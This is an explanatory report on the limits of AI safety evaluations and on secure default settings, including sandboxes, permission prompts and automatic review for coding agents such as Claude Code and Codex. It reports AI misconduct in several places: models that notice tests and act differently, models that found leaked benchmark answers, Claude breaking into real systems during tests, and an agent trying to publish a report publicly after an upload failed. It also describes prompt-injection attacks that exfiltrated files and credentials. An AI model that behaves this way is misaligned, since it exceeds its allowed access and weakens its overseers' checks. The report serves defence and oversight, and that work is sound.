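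*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that developers underestimate their models in this way and rarely explain why their results show that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged a similar limit in its tests of Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. It said the model would probably have done better in simulated hacking exercises if allowed to generate more text.

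The effect of better prompting can be small. On ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 of the 16 scored steps. The average rose to 10.75 when the testing software prompted the model to continue each time it stopped early.

Skilled human help may matter more. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, but Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 was approaching the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, which concerns new weapons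 rather than known ones.

Written tests can also overstate the danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles to making a weapon, so a high score is not strong evidence that an amateur could succeed. Epoch AI thinks settling the question will probably require studies of people doing physical work with a model's help. It still judged that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible.

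The best available remedy is to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, pair subject experts with people skilled at getting the most from it, and keep raising the limits on time and text until the score stops improving. Even then, the score shows only the minimum the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

### Questions that the model has seen before

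A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions. Providers can include public test questions in training data without noticing, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Anthropic first stated that it had trained the model only on the puzzles published for training, but later reported, in a correction in the model's *System Card* (2025), that the training data had also included the public test puzzles. The reported scores were still valid because they came from a separate set of puzzles that the model had not seen.

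Models with web access can also find answers during a test. BrowseComp measures how well a model locates obscure information online, but people have posted some of its answers in academic papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and used that knowledge to obtain the answers. Anthropic checked one set of results and found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

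Leaked test questions do the most damage in tests of good behaviour, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safety test will look safer than it is. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking benchmark will instead look more dangerous than it is, and the provider will probably be too cautious.

Providers can keep some questions private or write new ones after training ends, as OpenAI did for Astra with recently published browser flaws. They should also check the scoring. In separate criteria for evaluations, Anthropic recommends comparing automated graders with human experts and reporting how often they agree. It also suggests reading a sample of the transcripts by hand and considering a different AI model for grading than the one being tested.

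### Models that recognise a test

Capable models often notice that they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that a model will behave well only while it thinks somebody is checking.

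Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore look safer because it guesses a test's purpose correctly, or less safe than it is because it guesses wrongly.

Models are recognising tests more often. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for publishing such figures while barely estimating how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result.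 Anthropic had concluded that test awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its overall assessment of Mythos 5, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

The most direct remedy is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has started to track how the two differ. Before release, however, a provider can draw only on its own staff's use and small pilots for this comparison. Until it has more data, it can make its tests more realistic and report how they differ from real use.

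### Short tests

The UK AI Security Institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model. Another outside tester, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get past the safeguards on a single task, writing ransomware, and failed. If success were equally likely in every hour, 20 hours without one would still be compatible with an average of one success every seven hours. Anthropic said the private contest had few attempts partly because it was short.

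More testing time before release would help, but it delays a useful product, and no testing period can match the hours that attackers have afterwards. The alternative is to keep testing after release, as happened with Fable 5, where both the bug bounty and the institute's work continued after launch. This helps only if the provider is ready to act on a late finding by changing a safeguard or restricting access. Until the provider does so, the public may be exposed to flaws that a longer test would have found.

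Evaluators can also start before a model is nearly finished. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, speak to staff and follow the decisions about its release.

### Evaluators whom the provider pays or chooses

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, for this work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. An evaluator in that position has reasons to avoid upsetting the company it evaluates, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. There are also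 no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave similar access to METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists independence among the requirements for an evaluator, which includes holding no equity in the company. METR has six people at Anthropic, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. This makes it harder to suppress an unwelcome result, although Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access.

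Preparing for an outside review can expose problems before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company had missed one of the four cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, the company had prioritised speed and overlooked some relevant records, which staff found while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the four. That clean result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other Claude models.

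Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly report whether the evidence supports them. This would make it harder for a provider to present a narrow test as general approval. Independent funding would be a better remedy for evaluators' financial dependence on providers. Until that is available, evaluators can publish their findings without the provider's approval and disclose who pays them.

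### A tested version that differs from the released one

Providers test while they are still building, so many results describe a model other than the one they release. Most of the outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards, like the public contest, used Opus 4.8 as the underlying model. The safeguards include a detector that reads the model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model. Anthropic believed that the two models' safeguards were similar but acknowledged that they were not identical.

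The same problem affected tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's biology experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without trained refusals. The company expected that version's abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly.

A hosted product also keeps changing after release. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had changed how the safeguard that limits Fable 5's use in developing advanced AI models worked. Classifier settings and standard instructions also vary between the chat app and other services, and Anthropic updates them on a different schedule from the models. Anthropic therefore describes its results for harmful requests as a snapshot from early June.

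Some testers should receive exactly what customers will get. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, received the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. A provider that tests a stand-in can repeat a sample of the attacks on the final product to check whether the results hold. It should also state which version and settings each result describes, and repeat the most important tests after every significant change.

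## Why make the most secure setting the default?

Testing misses some flaws, and a product's default settings help determine how many people those flaws can hurt. The case for secure defaults comes from ordinary software. In CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published seven months before the AI guidelines, ten agencies from seven countries asked technology manufacturers to take on more of the security work. CISA summarised part of the aim as "out-of-the-box user protections by default at no extra charge".

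The agencies revised the guidance that October. According to Carahsoft (2024), a technology reseller, in the new version they tell manufacturers to eliminate default passwords, discourage unsafe old features and shorten their hardening guides, the instructions customers follow to make a product safer after buying it. A long guide suggests that the manufacturer has left much of that work to its customers.

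Five arguments support this advice. They depend on different facts, and some settings satisfy only one or two of them.

### Most users never change settings

If people keep a product's default settings, the provider effectively decides how secure they are. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from laboratory and field experiments with 73,675 participants. Each compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. The average effect was considerable, at 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

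The effect varied widely. Defaults had the expected effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no significant effect in ten and the opposite effect in two. They worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The researchers sorted the decisions into consumer, health and environmental categories, with none for computer security, so 27 points is a poor forecast of the effect of any particular software setting.

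Asking everyone to choose can sometimes work almost as well as setting a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on organ donation, in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when nothing was selected in advance. A provider could also make users choose during setup, but this would work only if they understood the question, and few people have a view on which network ports to close.

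Software companies' records are more relevant, though they are not experiments. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. When Microsoft first offered it to all organisations using its office software, less than 2% of monthly users had it, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*, reported that about 9% had it by the most optimistic measure, despite "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops".

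In October 2019 Microsoft began switching it on for new customer organisations, as part of a package called security defaults. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new organisations had received the package and more than 5,000 existing ones had chosen it. Only a few hundred had opted out. New customers have fewer old programs that a stricter setting might break, so older customers might have opted out more often. Even so, the difference from 9% is much larger than the average effect in the experiments.

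Inertia also keeps insecure defaults in place, including in AI services. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of organisations that rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Microsoft's AI service creates long-lived access keys by default, and a thief who copies one can use it until it is revoked. Among organisations using Microsoft's cloud, 97% left this default unchanged, while 17% of those using Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, used its long-lived keys. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a key can exist without being used, but an unused key can still be stolen.

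### The provider knows the risks better

A provider sees attacks on all its customers. Microsoft, for example, estimated from its records that multi-factor authentication could stop more than 99.9% of account break-ins at organisations. It also found that one common attack, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, came entirely through old sign-in methods that could not require a second proof of identity. A small company with no IT staff, such as a dentist's office, could hardly have worked this out, because it may notice only the attack that succeeds.

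Users may not know which protections they have. Windows XP came with a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network traffic. Yet most consumers running Windows XP told JupiterResearch they had no firewall software installed, according to Microsoft's *Joe Wilcox on Sasser/Firewalls/XPSP2*.

However, providers know less about what each customer needs. Microsoft's security defaults block the old sign-in methods, and The Register (2020) warned that disabling those methods in Microsoft's e-mail system would break some applications. When Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall in a 2004 update, CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) told users to back up their data first because the update might interfere with some programs. AI providers face a similar problem when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request because it cannot identify the user or their purpose.

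A provider can often find out in advance which customers a stricter default would disrupt. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined a setting that makes credentials on Amazon's virtual machines harder to steal by requiring a safer method of access. Only 32% of the machines enforced the setting, but 70% had used only the safer method for two weeks, so their owners could have enforced it without losing any function. When Microsoft extended security defaults to existing customers in 2022, it used this kind of information to start with organisations that were not actively using the old sign-in methods.

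A provider may know the risks and still not act on them. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, based on data from autumn 2023, the security engineer Brad Geesaman argues that cloud companies choose insecure defaults because they make a service easier to adopt. Customers find these settings hard to tighten once everything works.

### One change replaces millions

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows without users having to click on anything. Microsoft had published a patch in mid-July, but each computer's owner had to install it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported within days that Microsoft would change the Windows XP firewall's default setting in new copies of the system. An update called Service Pack 2 later turned the firewall on in almost all configurations.

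Infections were much rarer on Windows XP computers with Service Pack 2. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports that Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of removals by Microsoft's malware removal tool, and the two earlier editions of Windows XP for 63%, after adjusting for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows. Figures for early 2007 in Rains's *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* imply a smaller gap, with the tool finding malware about a fifth as often on Service Pack 2 as on the original Windows XP.

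These comparisons are between people who had updated and people who had not, and the update changed much more than the firewall. Matt Braverman, who wrote the Microsoft report that CRN covered, said he could not claim that Service Pack 2 was the only reason for the low figure. Its users also got reminders to turn on automatic updates, and they may have been more careful. The best evidence for the firewall itself is that Microsoft found few cases of Blaster or Sasser, similar worms that the firewall was suited to stopping, on updated computers, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

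Attackers had other ways in. eWeek's *Microsoft: Stealth Rootkits Are Bombarding XP SP2 Boxes* describes malware that reached updated computers because people opened attachments or clicked links in messages. A firewall that blocks uninvited traffic does little to stop a program the user decides to run.

The results for multi-factor authentication are also promising, but they don't come from experiments either. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that the 30 million organisations with security defaults had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. These organisations were mostly newer customers, which may have had fewer attackers or fewer old accounts. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had automatically enrolled over 150 million people in two-step verification and seen a 50% decrease in compromised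 accounts among them. That wording suggests a before-and-after comparison of the same accounts, but SC Media's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* took it as a comparison between enrolled and unenrolled accounts. Either way, part of the difference could have other causes.

The evidence from cloud storage is more mixed. Companies that keep files in online containers have often exposed private data by mistakenly making a container public. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023. In Datadog's samples, the share of Microsoft containers that anyone could read fell from 5% in autumn 2023 to 2.6% in September 2024. Amazon had made a similar change in April 2023, but its share stayed at about 1.5%.

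Amazon's 2023 change had less to fix because, according to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), the block had already been the default since 2018 for customers who created buckets through Amazon's management website. The change extended the default to buckets created by other software but didn't affect existing buckets. This limitation is common, because a new default doesn't change old installations unless the provider also updates them. Similarly, in 2024 the safer credential setting on Amazon's virtual machines was in force on 42% of machines launched within the previous two weeks, but on 10% of those more than a year old.

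Central control can also spread a provider's mistake to every customer. Besides automatic updates, NCSC and CISA ask AI providers to offer previews and numbered versions of their programming interfaces, so customers can test a new version before relying on it.

### Insecure users harm third parties

The Mirai attacks of 2016 are the clearest case of insecure products harming people who never bought them. Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by guessing factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) describes how it tried ten username and password pairs on each device, from a list of just 62. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

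The attackers used these devices to flood websites and networks with traffic until they stopped working. Over five months, the researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in 85 countries. An attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. About 40% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, and half of the targets were in the United States.

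The owner of a hijacked camera might never notice, and would gain little by changing its password. Better information wouldn't fix that, because the harm falls on other people. The manufacturer could have kept attackers from guessing the password by giving each device its own random one. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend this as a first step, along with closing unneeded network ports by default. They also recommend automatic updates, because they expect later attacks to exploit software flaws instead of passwords.

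One Mirai variant infected Deutsche Telekom customers' routers through a flaw in their remote management system. The company then repaired the routers quickly because its remote access also let it update them automatically.

In Datadog's 2023 data, 13% of virtual machines on Google's cloud accepted traffic from the internet, compared with 7% on Amazon's and 3% on Microsoft's. Datadog suspected that Google's figure was higher because its default network allowed remote logins from anywhere. However, the three clouds have different customers, and some of them will have opened their machines on purpose. The databases most often exposed across the three clouds were MongoDB, Redis, Microsoft SQL Server and Elasticsearch. Attackers can find exposed databases with search engines that index devices instead of web pages. This puts people at risk who have no say over the settings, such as patients whose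 records a clinic stores.

Many public files are meant to be public, so exposure does not always mean a leak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public storage buckets it scanned from October 2024 to March 2025.

### A user who loosens a setting has made a choice

Someone who never opens the settings menu has not meaningfully accepted the risks of the default settings. When the default is secure, the people at greater risk are those who changed it. National Law Review describes the agencies' guidance similarly, saying that customers of a product that is secure by default know they may expose themselves to risk by departing from its settings.

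A person following an online tutorial may switch off a protection because the instructions say to, and in a company the administrator chooses the settings for everyone else. The 2023 guidance therefore recommends noticeable alerts when a product is in an unsafe state. But people who see an alert ten times a day learn to dismiss it, and an AI agent that asks permission for every small step could lead users to do the same. Providers should save alerts for the few changes that matter.

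Some people who switch off a default are better protected afterwards. Most of the few hundred organisations that left Microsoft's security defaults did so to use Conditional Access, a product with finer controls. Others leave because the default does not suit them. The Register criticised security defaults as "all or nothing", meaning that an organisation could not exempt one old application and keep the rest of the protections.

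Some setting has to apply at the start, and an open default steers people just as much as a secure one, so the objection that secure defaults treat adults like children is weak. It is weaker still when the setting protects third parties. It has most force when the user alone bears the risk and the secure setting gets in the way of something they want to do. In that case, they should be able to change it easily. Providers also have a practical reason to be careful, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. If a company presents data collection as a security feature, its customers may start rejecting real protections as well.

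### How much a secure default is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A product has a million installations. Each installation has a yearly breach risk of 2% with the open setting and 0.2% with the secure setting.

| Setting on delivery | What users do | Installations left open | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5% tighten it | 950,000 | 19,100 |
| Secure | 5% loosen it | 50,000 | 2,900 |
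| Secure, but inconvenient | 40% loosen it | 400,000 | 9,200 |
| Secure, with no other option | Nobody gets round it | 0 | 2,000 |

If *s* is the share of installations left open, the number of breaches a year is 2,000 + 18,000 × *s*. Each percentage point of installations kept secure therefore prevents 180 breaches a year. A secure default that is easy to use prevents 16,200 breaches a year compared with an open default. If the secure default is so inconvenient that 40% of users loosen it, nearly two-fifths of that benefit is lost.

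Usability can therefore matter more than strength. Suppose the provider weakens the secure setting, which doubles its yearly risk to 0.4% but means only 5% of users switch it off. There would be 4,800 breaches, about half as many as with the stricter setting that 40% switch off.

The example assumes that nearly everyone keeps the default. If the default moved 27% of installations, the average effect in the experiments, it would prevent about 4,900 breaches. The few hundred opt-outs at Microsoft suggest that a well-designed security default can do much better than that, at least among new customers.

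Lost time counts too. If the secure setting takes each user an hour a year, changing from the open default to the easy secure one takes 900,000 more hours, or about 56 hours for each breach prevented. That is worthwhile if a breach ruins a business, but not if it only means resetting a password. The calculation should include harm to third parties, which a customer deciding alone would probably leave out.

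### Default or only option

In the example, the agencies' first choice, a secure setting with no alternative, prevents 900 more breaches than the easy default, but only if people accept it. If more than 5% of users found a workaround as risky as the open setting, there would be more breaches than with the default. Workarounds may also be riskier than an official setting, because the provider can't see them or warn users about them. An employee who can't share a file through the company's system might send it from a personal account.

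Removing the less secure option makes most sense when hardly anyone has a good reason to want it. Nobody needs a camera with the same password as thousands of others, so a manufacturer can abolish factory passwords with little downside. Public storage has legitimate uses, such as hosting images for a website, and Amazon lets customers turn off its block on public access. Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets* noted that those customers might have to rewrite the scripts that create their storage.

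Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* set out a plan to enrol 150 million users in two-step sign-in automatically and to require it of two million YouTube creators. One reason to be stricter with creators than with ordinary users is that a thief who takes over a channel can use it to deceive the channel's audience.

Mandatory security can work when the provider makes it tolerable. From 2012 Microsoft introduced minimum security standards for personal accounts, including those used for Xbox and Hotmail, and Weinert admits to "some angst" over having to register a second proof of identity. But between 2014 and 2019, the share of people who could recover a lost password without help rose from under 20% to over 90%, and account retention increased by more than 10%. This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, because Microsoft changed other things in those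 years. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the rules drove people away, and a second proof of identity probably helped users who had forgotten their passwords.

A provider can also let customers turn off secure defaults but limit who can do so or how much they can turn off at once. Microsoft allows only people with a senior administrative role to configure security defaults, so an ordinary employee cannot turn them off for a whole organisation. Amazon's customers can open one storage bucket and leave the others closed, which weakens security far less than a single switch that removes every protection.

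## What are secure defaults for AI agents and self-hosted models?

A badly chosen setting may let a chatbot give a harmful answer. An agent can change files, run programs and use accounts, so the same mistake may lead to a deleted database or a leaked password, even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

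### What the settings control

Much of the protection comes from a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. The agent can work freely within those limits. The main settings determine what the limits are and what happens when the agent tries to go beyond them. Each secure default has some drawback for the user.

- Files: the agent reads and changes only the folder that the user has chosen for the task. It can't consult a related project elsewhere on the disk without asking.
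- Network: access is off, or limited to approved sites, so the agent can neither download harmful code nor send data out. Many routine jobs then fail. Teaching slides from UT Austin warn that software installations don't work in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, until the user turns the network on.
- Commands: those that stay inside the sandbox run without asking, and the rest wait for approval. A job left running overnight may stop at the first question.
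- Accounts: the agent gets only the access it needs, such as permission to read a database but not to change it, through a temporary key that its owner can revoke. Someone has to set this up for every tool.
- Stored data: the system deletes working files when a session ends and keeps the user's prompts out of activity logs. The user can't pick up the work later, and a company has less evidence if something goes wrong.

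The last default conflicts with the 2023 guidelines' recommendation to keep good security logs. As a compromise, OpenAI's Codex exports activity records only if the customer asks for them, and even then leaves out the text of prompts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability.

### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

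Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both write and run software on a programmer's own computer, but their defaults rely on different kinds of protection. The table covers sessions with a person at the keyboard and is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of mid-2026, and Anthropic's guide to permission modes from late November.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files | Allowed in the project folder, except for its version history and Codex's own settings | Allowed in the project folder, except for protected files |
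| Running commands | Allowed inside the sandbox | A classifier checks most commands first; the sandbox is a separate option |
| Network | Off for commands; web searches use stored copies of pages | Available; the classifier reviews commands that use it |
| Crossing a boundary | The user decides | The classifier decides, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

By default, Codex has a fixed limit on what it can reach. OpenAI recommends giving it read-only access in folders without version control, where changes are harder to undo. The desktop app also follows the 2023 guidelines' advice to keep riskier capabilities off at first. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, "Full access" appears in the permissions menu only after the user enables it in the app's settings.

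Claude Code's default relies more on judgement, using a classifier to block commands such as those that would send sensitive data out, delete files that existed before the session or deploy new code to production. Claude can read files anywhere on the computer, but it asks for permission the first time it looks outside the project folder. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged otherwise.

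Claude Code and Codex have also differed in what happens when a sandbox fails. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in May 2026, and if a user turned it on but it could not start, the program showed a warning and ran commands without it. Administrators could configure it to block the commands instead. OpenAI tightened Codex over the summer. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a failure in the Linux and Windows sandboxes now blocks access to forbidden files instead of allowing it. OpenAI also removed a popular shortcut for running Codex without approval prompts.

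### Why asking every time fails

When Claude Code first shipped, it could read files freely but had to ask permission before changing them, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

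A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer let through 99.1% of the requests in a test where people had already approved them all.

The better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers took part in a coding study without being told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

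The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at stake, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Programmers at work may well do better, but they would have to do several times better for a prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

Many people also turn off permission prompts, partly or completely. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

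Running an agent in a sandbox removes many of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

Fewer approval prompts should make people pay more attention to each one, but this has limits. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Programmers may be poor at this kind of checking or trust the agent too much. Both companies have responded by having a second model do the checking.

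### How well automatic review works

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox unchanged and has a separate agent review requests to leave it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate because the main agent is trying to finish a task and may treat a refused permission as another obstacle. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

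Claude Code's classifier generally receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. This keeps instructions hidden in that content from reaching the classifier directly.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped six that it had allowed. Results on subtler mistakes are similar or slightly worse. Anthropic had earlier estimated that the classifier missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user wanted, and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of overeager actions in artificial test cases. At that rate, if the misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten such actions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

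Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the experiment, because auto mode was opt-in at the time and the people who chose it may have worked on different tasks or given clearer instructions. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

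In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and later extended it to the rest. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, although some were asked whether they wanted to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection with 72 attack scenarios, each tried ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. By the rule of three, 720 independent failures would put the attack success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the ten attempts at each scenario are very similar. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit is about 4%.

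The classifier accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. The comparison with Codex may also already be outdated, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review a week before Anthropic published the figures.

Both companies warn against relying on automatic review alone. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which a misleading request got past OpenAI's reviewer, and they note that the reviewer does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". By that standard, Claude Code's default is incomplete because the classifier is on by default but users must enable the sandbox separately. Codex's default has a firmer boundary but leaves exceptions to a person who may be tired. For work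 with valuable data, the safer configuration in either product combines a sandbox with automatic review and requires human approval for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Prompt injection and broad permissions

An agent that follows instructions hidden in a document lets whoever wrote those instructions use its permissions. If the agent can read the whole disk and use the network freely, the attacker can too. Narrow permissions don't prevent the attack, but they limit what the attacker can do.

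Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The virtual machine can access little beyond the folder the user has selected, and the user's passwords stay outside it. Anthropic chose this design because Cowork's users often can't judge a technical command, and it did not want their safety to depend on approving one.

An outside researcher reported that a file containing hidden instructions could make Cowork send other files from the same folder to an attacker. The data left through an internet address that the network filter allowed because Cowork needed it to function. The sandbox worked as designed and confined the theft to that folder. Anthropic had mistakenly treated an approved address as harmless, even though the attacker could also use every service available there. The filter now also checks whose account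 the traffic belongs to.

A classifier may not help if the user passes on the malicious instructions. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, playing the attacker in an internal exercise, persuaded a colleague to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary-looking steps along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request appeared to come from the user, so nothing about it looked suspicious. Keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the attack.

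The timing of a permission prompt matters too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic learned of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a downloaded project could run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

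Strong isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor agents. The barrier around Cowork keeps out the security software that many companies use to watch their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Model servers and agents open to the internet

People who run AI software themselves have no provider watching for misuse. By default, Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. A user can change one setting to reach it from elsewhere, but it will then answer anyone on the internet unless something else blocks them.

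SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint project with Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Only a fraction were reachable at any one time. In the scans, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings. About 48% reported support for tool calling, which lets a model operate other software, though this doesn't show which tools their owners had connected. Strangers can use such a server at the owner's expense, for example to write spam.

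Other counts vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,000 exposed servers in February, none of which required credentials. Cisco Talos found 1,139 in September 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reports that the same search returned over 25,000 in April 2026, and thinks better indexing explains only part of the increase. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) relayed a warning from the security company Cyera about a flaw that could let attackers get data from exposed servers without logging in. LeakIX argues that a password would not remove such flaws but would keep strangers from reaching them.

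Ollama's default is secure, but if someone changes it, no other protection replaces it. Developers could fix this by making the software refuse outside connections until the owner sets a password.

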